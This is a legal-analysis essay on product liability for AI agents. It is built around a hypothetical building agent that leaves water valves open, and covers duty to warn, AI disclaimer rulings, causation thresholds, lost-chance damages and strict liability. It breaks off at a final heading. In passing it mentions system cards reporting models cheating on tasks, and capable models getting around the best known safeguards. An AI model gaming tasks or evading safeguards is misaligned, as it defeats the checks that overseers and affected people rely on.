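A developer whose design passes the risk-utility test can still be liable for the remaining floods if it didn't warn customers adequately. Under section 2(c) of the 1998 Restatement, inadequate warnings about foreseeable risks are themselves a defect. The neighbour would argue that a property manager who had known about the open valves would have sent a caretaker round after each run.

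### Which risks, to whom and how specifically

The rule covers foreseeable risks, so a developer doesn't have to disclose a danger that nobody could have discovered, but it can't avoid the duty to warn by failing to look for dangers. Comment j to section 402A, the older rule, requires a warning if the seller knows of a danger or should know of it through reasonable skill and foresight. A developer that tested the agent 300 times and saw no floods may not have known they could happen. Whether it should have known depends on whether 300 runs were a reasonable test for software that would run a million times a year.

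Under the same comment, sellers needn't warn about generally known dangers, such as those of alcohol. Developers will argue that everybody knows AI makes mistakes. That is probably true by now, but a property manager can know it without knowing that this agent leaves valves open, or that the old, slow valves are the problem.

Sellers must usually warn the foreseeable users of a product. Prescription drugs are the main exception, because the manufacturer can warn the doctor, who then weighs the risk for each patient. Lawyers call the doctor a learned intermediary. The user of the building agent is the property manager, so a developer that sells through a reseller should make sure the warning reaches the manager.

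Most courts judge a warning's content by whether it was reasonable, according to Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The Southern District of Ohio's *Williams v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), another polio vaccine case, quotes a fuller standard from Ohio law, under which a warning must fairly indicate the nature of the danger with an intensity that matches the risk. A warning can fail that standard by being late, reluctant in tone or lacking in urgency.

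Many AI warnings do badly by that standard. In May 2023, according to a court filing by OpenAI, the text under ChatGPT's input box read: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." A similar warning for the building agent would hardly help a manager decide whether to send someone to check a valve.

| Possible warning | What the property manager still doesn't know |
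|---|---|
| "The agent may make mistakes." | What kind, how often, where, and what to do |
| "The agent may leave a valve open." | How often, where, and what to do |
| "The agent leaves a valve open in about 1 run in 250." | Where, and what to do |
| "With valves of type X, about 1 run in 12 ends with the valve open. Expect four floods a year unless someone checks after every run." | Very little |

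A developer can write the last version only if it has measured the harm rate for this task and found out where the floods happen. The warning also needs a date and a version number, since an update can change the rate. A developer can't do this for every task that a general-purpose agent might attempt, and a list of 500 harm rates would be no more useful than one vague sentence. The developer could reasonably give figures for the common tasks and the severe harms, and a general caution for everything else.

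### A one-in-a-million risk

The live polio vaccine cases show that even a very small risk can require a specific warning. Glynn Davis was 39 when he took Wyeth's Type III vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana, in March 1963. Within thirty days he had symptoms of polio, which left him paralysed from the waist down. Six months earlier, the US Surgeon General had put the vaccine's risk at less than one case per million doses, mostly among adults, and had publicly recommended limiting mass campaigns with it to children. Wyeth put excerpts from his report in a leaflet with each 100-dose bottle, but the pharmacist who gave out the vaccine never read the leaflet, and the posters only urged people to "KO Polio".

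In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), Judge Merrill accepted that the vaccine was what Wyeth meant to make and that its benefits justified selling it. Comment k therefore protected Wyeth only if it had given a proper warning. Wyeth argued that a risk below one in a million was too small to mention. The court rejected this purely statistical approach and asked whether the risk, given its severity as well as its probability, called for "a true choice judgment, medical or personal".

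The court thought it did for Davis. The government had predicted that about 0.9 in a million people over 20 would catch polio naturally in 1962, so his risk without the vaccine seemed about as great as his risk from it. The choice was much easier for children and teenagers, whose natural risk was 7.6 in a million and whose risk from the vaccine was close to zero.

Friedman criticises this comparison in *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?*, and it does have a serious flaw. The 0.9 was a rate for one year, but a vaccine protects for many. If the protection lasted ten years and the natural rate stayed the same, Davis would have faced about 9 chances in a million without the vaccine and less than 1 with it. He might well have taken it anyway. But the flaw bears more on what the warning should have contained than on whether Davis needed one. A warning about an agent can mislead in the same way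 if it gives the rate per run and the manager has to work out the risk per building over five years.

In the second case, a nurse gave the vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, in May 1970. Anita developed polio about two weeks later and was paralysed from the waist down. The nurse had read Wyeth's leaflet, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on. Anita's mother, whose main language was Spanish, signed a form that released the state from liability but contained no warning.

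In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals court upheld a jury's $200,000 award against Wyeth. Judge Wisdom held that Wyeth knew or should have known that clinics gave its vaccine to all comers without a doctor's judgment about each patient, so it had to warn recipients, or see that somebody else did, in terms they could understand. The paediatricians' professional body argued that warnings would frighten and confuse people and were unnecessary once experts had recommended vaccination for everybody. Wisdom replied that each person has a right to "choose and control what risk he will take" unless a doctor who knows them has weighed the risk.

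He considered the choice a real one because the risk was "foreseeable statistically, although unknowable individually" and because parents had an alternative in the injected vaccine, which used killed virus. Critics thought the court had underestimated the harm such rulings could do. The Cato Institute's *Vaccines and Product Liability* argued that the rulings threatened public health in order to compensate a few victims, and Congress later protected vaccine makers from many lawsuits.

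Both of Wisdom's reasons apply to the building agent. Nobody can tell which run will end in a flood, but the developer can predict the yearly total, and the manager can choose a caretaker or a timer instead. The flood rate of 0.4%, or 4,000 in a million, is more than 4,000 times the vaccine's rate of harm. A $5,000 flood is far less serious than paralysis, so a court might not require a warning if the flood rate were one in a million. At 0.4%, the developer would struggle to argue that the risk was too small to mention. The public health argument against warnings is also weak here, because nobody is worse off if a property manager flushes the pipes some other way.

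### Two rulings on AI disclaimers

Two recent legal claims over false statements that damaged someone's reputation have tested how far an AI company's general disclaimers protect it. The first arose in May 2023, when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025 without a trial.

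The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, had seen repeated disclaimers, and found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The think tank AEI reports that ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link he supplied. Walters also lost because he could not show that OpenAI was at fault and because he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. Goldman therefore thinks the case offers only limited lessons about AI companies' liability.

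In the second ruling, on 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026). Searching for one publisher's online name plus the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The summary linked the publishers to unrelated companies, a link that none of the cited pages made.

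Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people are normally liable for the statements they make even if others can check them. The overview was complete in itself and included no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every answer.

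Google also relied on the variability of its system. The publishers' searches on 20 and 26 January had produced different summaries, and the disputed text had disappeared by the hearing. Google attributed this to machine learning and argued that there was no risk of repetition. The court still granted most of the requested order, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

Most of the difference between the two results comes from what each claimant had to prove. Walters wanted damages, so he had to show that a reader might have believed the accusation, that OpenAI was at some fault and that he had suffered a loss. The publishers wanted an order to stop, which German law allows without fault, and the court judged the summary from the viewpoint of ordinary users instead of one sceptical journalist. The disclaimers differed too. OpenAI's was directly under the box where Riehl typed, whereas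 Google put its further explanations behind a three-dot menu. Even a prominent disclaimer might not have protected Google, given the court's point about usefulness.

Neither ruling settles the question. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google planned to appeal the Munich decision. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that are in line with Munich's, and the Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects general disclaimers to count for less as people come to rely on AI at work.

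The Georgia ruling would do little to help the developer of the building agent. A false accusation does no harm if the only person who reads it doesn't believe it, so a disclaimer that makes the reader sceptical can prevent the injury. A disclaimer can't prevent a flood this way, because water runs through the ceiling whatever the property manager believes. The ruling would matter more if the agent had only told the caretaker that the valve was shut, because liability would then depend partly on whether the caretaker should have trusted the message.

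### A warning in place of a safer design

Under the old comment j, a product with a warning was not defective if it was safe for anyone who followed the warning. A developer could have left out the interlock and warned users about the valves instead. Comment l to section 2 of the 1998 Restatement rejects that approach. A maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

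In the valve example, suppose the developer warns every manager, and 30% of them respond by sending a caretaker who catches every open valve. That leaves 2,800 floods a year. The interlock would prevent 2,100 of these, saving $10.5 million at a cost of $6 million, so the developer should still fit it. Without counting the caretakers' wages, the interlock would stop being worth its cost only if the warning worked in more than 60% of buildings.

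### People who never see the warning

Warnings protect the neighbour even less. The neighbour can sue because the developer failed to warn the property manager, since the Restatement doesn't limit claims to buyers. But if the developer did warn the manager properly, that claim fails, whether or not the manager acted on the warning. If the manager ignored it, the neighbour would have a stronger negligence claim against the manager. A good warning that nobody follows therefore mainly moves liability from the developer to the deployer, without making the neighbour's flat any less likely to flood. Geistfeld's proposal to judge malfunctions by what warned consumers expect raises the same problem for third parties.

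The developer also can't treat the manager's acceptance of the risk as the neighbour's. Wisdom rejected a similar argument based on the form that Anita's mother signed, because people can't assume a risk they don't know about.

The polio vaccine harmed third parties too. Daniel Sheehan died after catching polio from his vaccinated daughter, and his family's lawsuit, described in an opinion by Chief Judge Howard, claimed that the vaccine was defective because nobody had warned them of that danger. A warning about contact polio lets a family ask for the killed vaccine instead, whereas a neighbour warned about an AI agent upstairs can buy a leak alarm and protect their belongings but has no say in whether the agent runs.

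### Approval requests that nobody reads

A developer can also put the warning into the task by having the agent ask the manager to confirm each shutdown. The manager then gets the warning in time to prevent a flood, but people who see 249 good shutdowns for every bad one may soon stop reading the warnings. Judges have noticed a similar problem with warnings about rare allergies. Judge Wisdom observed that consumers who don't know they have an allergy tend to assume the warning is meant for somebody else.

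The developer can improve the odds that people read the requests by asking less often. If only the 5% of buildings with old valves flood, it can limit the requests to those buildings. That leaves 50,000 requests a year, of which about one in twelve matters. The developer would have to test how many more people would read them.

The developer could also measure the problem from its own logs. If managers typically approve a shutdown within a second, the developer has good reason to think they aren't reading. In *Davis*, Wyeth's knowledge that its warnings weren't reaching the people who took the vaccine counted against it. A court could reason similarly about a developer that knows users approve by reflex and still relies on the approval step as a defence.

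### Whether a better warning would have changed anything

The claimant must also show that an adequate warning would have led someone to act differently. This can be hard to prove because it depends on what a person would have done with information they never had. Texas law, as Wisdom applied it, presumes that the user would have read and followed a proper warning, unless the manufacturer produces evidence to the contrary. Not every state makes this presumption.

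The Texas case from which he took the presumption shows how a manufacturer can defeat it. Jacobs was refilling his car's air conditioner when he connected a can of freon to the wrong side of the compressor, and the can exploded in his hand. The directions on the label didn't mention that danger, but Jacobs admitted he hadn't read them. The jury declined to find that the missing warning had caused his injury, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

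Wyeth made a similar argument against the Reyes family. Anita's mother had twice gone back to the clinic for more vaccine after Anita fell ill, which Wyeth said suggested that a warning would have made no difference. The court answered that nobody had told her of the danger even when she went back.

Whether a warning would have protected the flooded neighbour depends on how the property manager would have responded to it. The manager may well testify that they would have heeded it, but they have an obvious reason to say so, since it shifts the blame to the developer. How the manager responded to an earlier flood is probably better evidence. A manager who kept the agent running unsupervised after two floods would probably have ignored a warning in the manual. Unopened safety emails from the developer would also suggest that the manager would have ignored a warning.

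### New behaviour after the sale

Wyeth had no duty to warn when the vaccine first went on sale in early 1962, because nobody knew of the risk. The duty began once the danger became apparent. Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement extends this idea to products in general. A seller must warn after the sale if it knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk, it can identify and reach the people who need the warning, those people are probably unaware of the danger and can act on the warning, and the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

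The developer of a rented agent has a list of its customers and can quickly write to all of them, whereas ladder makers often can't find theirs. Sharkey concludes that developers can't ignore what emerges in use, even if they tested their models and documented the work before release. She points to drug makers, which must revise their labels as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking a drug to a serious hazard.

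How soon a developer should notice a change in the flood rate depends on how many floods are reported to it. The April update raised the rate from 25 to 40 in 10,000 runs, which would increase floods from about 48 a week to about 77. That is well outside normal variation, so a developer that learned of every flood would notice within a week or two. If managers reported only one flood in ten, it would take about ten weeks to collect as many reports as full reporting would produce in one. A developer that gave managers no easy way to report floods might never notice, and would have trouble explaining why it shouldn't be expected to have known.

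The developer can go back to the March version, which will often be better than issuing a warning. The developer should still tell managers about the weeks when the rate was higher, because some may have leaks they haven't found.

The company that supplied the model may also have a duty to warn. Sharkey draws on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that makers of ship equipment could have to warn about asbestos in parts that others added later. She suggests that a model's developer might similarly have to warn about, or guard against, dangerous uses it learns about. The analogy is imperfect for the valve because the Court limited the duty to equipment that required the dangerous part, and a general-purpose model doesn't need a valve to work.

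### Whether a system card is a warning

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish a system card with each major model. The card describes the model's abilities and reports the results of safety tests, which may include how often the model cheated on certain tasks. No court appears to have decided whether a system card satisfies the duty to warn, and the answer probably depends on who is reading the card.

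The case for counting a model card as a warning is strongest when the reader is a company that builds agents on a rented model. Its engineers can understand the test results and choose a different model, which makes the company a little like a doctor who reads a drug leaflet. If the card reported that the model often carries on when a device is slow to reply, the company could hardly claim it wasn't warned.

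The property manager is more like the people at the vaccine clinics. The manager may not know the model's name, and its system card can run to hundreds of pages but won't include the flood rate for flushing pipes. The vaccine leaflet had the right facts too, but it didn't warn people at the clinics because it stayed with the bottles. Merrill held that Wyeth had to warn consumers itself or oblige its purchaser to do so. A model supplier could similarly require agent builders by contract to pass on the results that matter to their customers.

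A system card is more likely to help the claimant, because it proves what the developer knew. Austin Litle and colleagues argue that a company that knows its legal research tool's error rate and still markets it as reliable has not adequately warned the lawyers who use it. They would also deny the company the learned intermediary defence if its marketing discouraged lawyers from weighing the risk themselves. On that reasoning, a developer that reports on page 140 of a technical document that its agent left valves open, but advertises "automatic shut-off" on its home page, would do badly in front of a jury.

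## Proving that a better design would have prevented the harm

Even if a jury agrees that the developer should have fitted the software check, the flooded neighbour must also prove that the missing check caused the flood. A draft by the American Law Institute treats conduct as a cause of harm "when the harm would not have occurred absent the conduct", which lawyers call but-for causation. In a civil case, the claimant has the burden of proving that causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%.

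The neighbour can easily prove that a better design would have prevented the flood if the court treats the open valve itself as the defect, because a closed valve would not have flooded anybody. Proof is hard when the defect is a missing safeguard. An engineer can often calculate whether a thicker axle would have held, but an agent with the safeguard still causes 25 floods in 10,000 runs, and this flood might have been one of them. Herbosch finds the same difficulty in claims over careless training, since even a well-trained agent sometimes makes harmful mistakes. He adds that people make mistakes too, which helps deployers. If caretakers forget the valve 100 times in 10,000, the neighbour can hardly show that using a caretaker instead of the agent would have prevented the flood.

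### The halving threshold

Suppose the agent as sold does 10,000 runs and causes 40 floods, and that the same runs with the interlock fitted and everything else unchanged would cause 10. If the interlock never causes a flood of its own, those 10 must be among the original 40, so it would have prevented the other 30. If nothing else is known about a particular neighbour's flood, there is therefore a 30 in 40 chance, or 75%, that the interlock would have prevented it.

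If a safer design lowers the harm rate from p to q, the chance that it would have prevented a given harm is (p − q)/p. The claimant needs this chance to be more than one half, so the design must more than halve the harm rate.

| Agent sold | Missing safeguard | Floods per 10,000 runs | Chance it would have prevented this flood | Proof of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Interlock | 40 falls to 10 | 75% | Succeeds |
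| No safeguard | Software check | 40 falls to 25 | 37.5% | Fails |
| Software check | Interlock | 25 falls to 10 | 60% | Succeeds |

The result in the second row is hard to defend. The check easily passes the risk-utility test, so leaving it out was unreasonable. But if the check is the only reasonable alternative, perhaps because the interlock blocks too many good runs, all 4,000 neighbours flooded each year lose their claims, including the 1,500 whom the check would have protected.

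A claimant can sometimes meet the threshold by combining precautions. Suppose a developer left out three safeguards, each of which would have cut floods by 30%. None is enough alone, but if they work independently, all three together would leave about 34% of the floods, so the chance that they would have prevented the harm is about 66%. A court should allow this combination if each safeguard is worth its cost when added to the others, because the claim concerns the whole design.

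### What the formula assumes

Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that the formula is exact under two conditions. First, the groups being compared must not differ in other ways that affect the harm. This is a constant worry in drug studies, but an expert can test two versions of an agent on identical simulated buildings. Second, the safer design must never cause a harm that the original would have avoided. Otherwise, the formula gives only a minimum. Suppose the check would have prevented 35 of the 40 floods but caused 20 new ones by closing the wrong valve. There would still be 25 floods in total, but the chance that the check would have prevented this neighbour's flood would be 35 in 40, or 87.5%.

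The formula also assumes that chance factors would have been the same under either design. Tian and Pearl hold background conditions fixed, and note that this assumption fails where randomness is intrinsic, as in quantum mechanics. An agent raises a similar problem if the proposed alternative is a retrained model, because that model would have made its own random choices on the night of the flood. If it floods in 0.25% of runs regardless of what the old model did, it would have had a 99.75% chance of avoiding this flood, and the neighbour would win easily.

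That argument would also apply to the original agent, which would have avoided the flood 99.6% of the time if given the same job again. Any trivial change that altered the random draws, such as a reworded greeting, would then count as preventing the flood. The formula seems the better rule because it gives zero to any change that leaves the harm rate the same. This problem hardly arises with the check or the interlock, because they act after the model has made its choice.

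### Relative risk in cases about drugs

American courts already use the same arithmetic in cases about drugs and toxic substances. Relative risk is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something divided by the rate among people who were not. A relative risk above two meets the halving threshold, because the rate without the exposure is less than half the rate with it. Omitting the interlock has a relative risk of 4 (40 divided by 10), and omitting the check has one of 1.6.

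The best-known ruling is Judge Kozinski's in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995). Two children had been born with malformed limbs after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Such defects occur in about one birth in 1,000 anyway, so Kozinski required proof that the rate among mothers who took the drug was more than two in 1,000. Every published study had found that the drug did not cause birth defects, and none of the children's experts would say that the rate was that high, so the children lost.

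Kozinski admitted that his standard would produce unjust results, because some people injured by a drug that raises a risk without doubling it would recover nothing. But if everybody who took the drug could recover, most of the money would go to people it did not injure. He overstated his case when he wrote that a relative risk below two "actually tends to disprove legal causation". *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) explains that such a figure only leaves causation unproved, because the formula gives a minimum probability of causation. A claimant with no other evidence still loses, but a judge shouldn't treat the figure as proof for the defendant.

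A 2005 American Law Institute draft describes a softer version of the rule, under which a more than doubled rate lets a jury find causation, and warns courts against turning scientific thresholds into rigid legal rules. *Causality and Association* (2007) reports a stricter argument that, because any measured ratio is only an estimate, the lower end of its 95% range should also exceed two. Even the interlock would barely pass that test. If 10,000 runs of each design produced 40 floods without the interlock and 10 with it, the lower end would be almost exactly two, and one more flood with the interlock would put it below two.

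The neighbour is better placed than the plaintiffs in the drug cases, because Bendectin may have had nothing to do with the children's injuries, whereas the agent certainly left the valve open. The only doubt is whether the developer's precaution would have prevented that.

### Evidence about this flood

An average can be wrong for a particular claimant. Kozinski gave the example of a birth defect with a relative risk of 1.5 for smoking and 1.8 for drinking. A smoker who doesn't drink might show that her own relative risk from smoking is above two by comparing only smokers and nonsmokers who don't drink.

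The neighbour can do something similar. Suppose that in 20 of the 40 floods the agent fails to send the closing command, and in the other 20 a faulty valve reports that it has shut when it hasn't. The check relies on the valve's report, so all 15 floods it prevents are of the first kind. The average chance that the check would have prevented a flood is 37.5%, but it is 75% for neighbours harmed by the first kind and zero for those harmed by the second. The log of the run would show which group this neighbour is in. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) gives the general principle that facts about the individual, or about the steps between cause and harm, can narrow the range of possible answers.

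Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit shows how an average can mislead. In a controlled trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given a drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who did not get it, so the formula gives a 12.5% probability that the drug caused a user's death. But records of patients who chose for themselves showed that the terminally ill avoided the drug. The 14 deaths without the drug were all among people who would never have chosen it, so the drug had killed every patient who chose it and died. A simulator that included many buildings where no manager would use the agent could mislead a court in the same way.

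The recorded run may give the most direct evidence. An engineer can feed the valve's recorded signals to the check and see whether it would have closed the valve. The answer may be a plain yes or no, because the random part of the run was the model's choice, and the log already records that choice. If the answer is yes, the 37.5% figure no longer matters.

For a retrained model, the engineer can restore the state just before the mistake and run both versions from there many times. If the old version floods the flat in 600 of 1,000 reruns and the new one in 100, the formula gives 83%. But the result depends on the starting point. If the engineer starts after the agent has moved on from the valve, both versions will flood the flat every time. If the engineer starts at the beginning of the task, the rates will be close to the averages for that building. The new model might also never have reached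 the recorded state, and the test would then understate its advantage. An expert should therefore report results from several starting points.

### Compensation for a lost chance

Sometimes there is no such evidence, and the claimant can show only a chance below 50% that the harm would have been avoided. Patients with serious illnesses are often in this position. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama first saw Dr Neil Birnbaum about stomach complaints in 1995. Birnbaum did not order the tests that found his cancer until May 1999, and Matsuyama died that October. The jury found that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the negligence began. Under the ordinary rule, his family would have recovered nothing for his death, because he would probably have died anyway.

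Chief Justice Marshall, in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), upheld an award of 37.5% of the full value of the death, or $328,125 out of $875,000. She treated the lost chance of survival as the injury but kept the usual standard of causation, so the family still had to prove that the doctor's negligence had more likely than not reduced that chance. In her view, the all-or-nothing rule was arbitrary because a patient with a 51% chance could recover everything and one with a 49% chance nothing, and it freed doctors from liability to patients with poor odds, however careless the treatment.

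By 2008, most states that had considered claims for a lost opportunity had accepted some form of them in medical cases. Michigan's legislature restricted them with a statute that bars such claims unless the opportunity was greater than 50%. Taylor (2008) interpreted that statute in *Stone v Williamson*.

Herbosch argues that these cases offer a model for AI, since in both settings a bad outcome can happen even with proper care. Courts mostly confine the doctrine to medicine, but he points out that people harmed by AI in other fields face the same problem of proof. He suggests extending the medical rules to them, shifting the burden of proof to the defendant, or requiring companies to keep logs.

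Shifting the burden of proof to the developer would do little for the neighbour if both sides accept the flood rates with and without the check, because the developer could show a 62.5% chance that the flood would have happened even with the check. The shift would help more where nobody knows the rates. Logs seem more useful because they can provide evidence about the actual run instead of an average.

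Marshall expressly limited her ruling to medical malpractice, for four reasons. Two of them apply at least as well to agents. Reliable statistics are more likely to exist for malpractice, and an expert can produce them for an agent by rerunning it thousands of times. Patients are less able than doctors to prevent the harm, and a neighbour cannot control the agent. Her third reason, that many patients have poor odds from the start, applies to agents if many useful safeguards cut a risk by less than half. The main obstacle is her fourth reason, that doctors undertake to give patients the best chance they can, because the developer never undertook anything towards the neighbour. An agent that gives a patient medical care would fit the doctrine much better.

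### How much to pay

Courts would also need to adjust Marshall's formula before using it for rare harms. The formula multiplies the full damages by the drop in the chance of survival caused by the negligence. In her example, the chance falls from 45% to 15% and the full damages are $600,000, so the award is $180,000. The neighbour's chance of staying dry on a given run was 99.6% without the check and would have been 99.75% with it, so the formula gives 0.15% of $5,000, or $7.50.

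That amount is the missing check's average cost to each neighbour per run, including those who stay dry. It would be fair compensation if every neighbour collected it every week, but only the flooded ones sue. Those neighbours should recover (p − q)/p of their loss, which is 37.5%, or $1,875. The same correction raises the award in Marshall's example to about $212,000, because 30 of every 85 patients who died would have survived with proper care. In Matsuyama's own case the two methods agree, because the jury's calculation assumed that the negligence left him no chance of survival.

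Courts could apply proportional damages to every claim or only to those that fail the 50% test. The *Loss of Chance* model instruction for Massachusetts juries takes the second approach. Jurors consider the lost chance only if they decide that the negligence did not cause the death or injury itself. The table assumes that every flooded neighbour sues a developer who fitted no safeguard.

| Safeguard the developer should have fitted | Harm it would have prevented a year | Developer pays under the ordinary rule | Proportional damages for everyone | Full damages above 50%, proportional below |
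|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | $15 million | $20 million | $15 million | $20 million |
| Software check | $7.5 million | Nothing | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |

Only proportional damages for everyone make the developer's total payments match the harm it caused in both rows. The Massachusetts approach eliminates the underpayment below 50% but keeps the overpayment above 50%.

Proportional damages pay individual neighbours too much or too little. With the interlock as the alternative, each receives $3,750. The 3,000 it would have protected are $1,250 short, and the other 1,000 are paid for floods that would have happened anyway. With the check, each receives $1,875, so the 1,500 it would have protected recover well under half of their loss. Telling the two groups apart requires better evidence, so a court should look for it before using the proportional figure. A neighbour whose log shows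 that the check would have worked should receive the full $5,000. Smaller awards also make it harder to pay for a lawsuit, and a claim worth $1,875 would rarely cover the fee of the expert who calculates the percentage.

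## Choosing between defect-based and strict liability

If the neighbour didn't have to prove a defect, they would only have to show that the agent left the valve open, that this caused the damage, and what the damage cost. Nobody would need to calculate how likely a better design was to have prevented the flood. The court wouldn't have to decide whether one bad run is a manufacturing defect, whether the interlock was worth $6 million, or whether the property manager would have read a warning.

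Strict liability in this full sense would matter most to the 1,000 neighbours a year whose flats flood even though the developer fitted the interlock. They probably recover nothing under the rules on design, but would recover $5 million in total under strict liability. It would also help people whose good design claims are too small to cover an expert's fee. The developer could still defend itself by proving that the pipe had burst before the agent acted, and a neighbour who heard the water and waited an hour would still recover less.

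A liability rule that doesn't require a defect needs some other limit, because nearly every product contributes to some accidents. A knife maker doesn't have to pay every cook who cuts a finger, since a sharp knife isn't defective. If a property manager orders the agent to empty a roof tank and the water runs into the flat below, the agent has done what it was told, and holding its developer liable would be odd. American common law limits strict liability to unusually dangerous activities. Some recent bills would limit it to very large harms or to actions that nobody intended.

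### Abnormally dangerous activities

Under section 20 of another volume of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement, *Physical and Emotional Harm*, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is already strictly liable for the resulting physical harm, including property damage. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Blasting meets both conditions because a careful crew can't fully control how far the shock travels, and few people use explosives.

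*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) explains why it matters whether care can prevent an accident. In January 1979, a tank car holding 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, began to leak in a railway yard near Chicago. About a quarter of the chemical escaped before workers closed a shut-off valve. The state made the railway that ran the yard spend about $981,000 on decontamination, and the railway sued American Cyanamid, which had made and shipped the chemical.

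Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected strict liability. The lid on the car's outlet had broken, and he blamed the leak on carelessness, since nothing about acrylonitrile made a leak unavoidable. Where care can prevent an accident, negligence law already gives people a reason to take it. Where care isn't enough, strict liability gives a company a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it, because the company must pay for the harm anyway. American Cyanamid could do little of this, because the railway network runs through cities and a detour might be longer and use worse track. Posner added that railways carry many chemicals at least as dangerous as acrylonitrile, so a ruling against this shipper would have affected many others.

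### Whether agents meet the conditions

Care would prevent 3,000 of the building agent's 4,000 yearly floods, so on Posner's reasoning negligence and design claims should cover those. Section 20 concerns the remaining risk, which is one flood in 1,000 runs, or one per building about every 19 years. A risk can be highly significant because accidents are very frequent or very severe, but these floods are neither. The court would also assume that the property manager takes care, for example by checking the old valves, which would cut the rate further. The building agent would therefore almost certainly fail the first condition, which requires a highly significant risk.

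The argument is stronger for agents that could do severe harm, such as one that runs a chemical plant. The court would have to ask whether careful safeguards work. If an agent causes an explosion because an engineer forgot to limit its permissions, the case resembles the broken lid. If a capable model sometimes gets around the best safeguards anyone knows how to build, the case resembles blasting. The answer may differ between models and change from year to year, so it is hard to settle in one lawsuit.

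Agents may also be too common to count as abnormally dangerous. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are using them in more and more of their operations. The comments to section 20 count electricity lines as common because they reach most buildings, even though only a few companies run them. A claimant would therefore describe the activity narrowly, as training the most powerful models, while a developer would describe it as using software to do routine jobs. Oddly, an activity can stop being abnormally dangerous merely by spreading. One justification is that people who impose similar risks on each other have less to complain about, but that doesn't apply to a neighbour who uses no agent.

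Courts have generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to companies that only sell something dangerous, such as gun makers, because the buyer carries on the activity. This reasoning would protect a developer that sells its agent inside a control box. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers is more exposed, since it takes part in every run.

Section 20 is also limited to physical harm, so neither PocketOS nor a company whose files an agent copied could recover under it unless a court treated lost data as damaged property. No court appears to have held that using an AI agent is abnormally dangerous, and most agents wouldn't meet these conditions.

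### The case for strict liability

Supporters of a broader rule begin with the harm that remains after everybody has been careful. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, compares developing the most capable AI models with blasting and storing explosives, and argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that a high degree of risk remains even with safeguards. For ordinary agents, the concern is fairness more than catastrophe. The developer and the managers gain from the agent, while 1,000 households a year lose $5,000 each to its remaining mistakes. Spread over a million runs, the total cost would be $5 a run, which a manager would hardly notice.

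David Vladeck made a similar argument in *Machines Without Principals* (2014) about driverless cars that crash for reasons nobody can explain. He argued that makers can spread the loss through their prices, that strict liability avoids an expensive search for fault that may not exist, and that developers may prefer a predictable rule. Agents' failures are easier to investigate than the crashes he had in mind, because an expert can rerun the agent and measure how often it causes harm. But the investigation can still cost as much as a flooded neighbour's claim is worth.

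The Future of Life Institute also argues that victims can't see the evidence they need to prove a defect, because the important decisions about design, training and safety happen inside a few companies. This is true, but a legislature could make proof easier while keeping the defect requirement. It could order developers to disclose their test results, as the EU's revised directive allows courts to do, or make the developer prove that its design was reasonable, as California does. Those measures would help a neighbour flooded because an agent lacked an interlock, but not one flooded despite the interlock, since full disclosure would only confirm that the developer had done what it should.

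A neighbour also never agreed to the risk and, unlike the property manager, can't read the warnings, negotiate the price or buy a timer. Law professor Gabriel Weil relies on this point in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to propose treating the training and use of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Without strict liability, companies have too little reason to count harm to outsiders as a cost. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), republished from The Conversation, argues more broadly that strict liability would shift risk from society to companies seeking vast revenues. The argument about consent doesn't apply to the developer's own customers, who can bargain.

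Strict liability would also remove an advantage that agents have over people. A jury will usually find a caretaker who forgets a valve negligent, and the employer then pays for the flood. At 100 floods in 10,000 visits, that costs $50 a visit. An agent with the interlock causes $5 of damage a run, but under the design rules its developer and the property manager probably pay none of it. Replacing the caretaker with the agent therefore saves the manager $50 a visit in damages, although the damage itself falls by only $45. Under strict liability the agent would still cost far less than the caretaker, so the rule would drive few managers away from it.

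### Objections and replies

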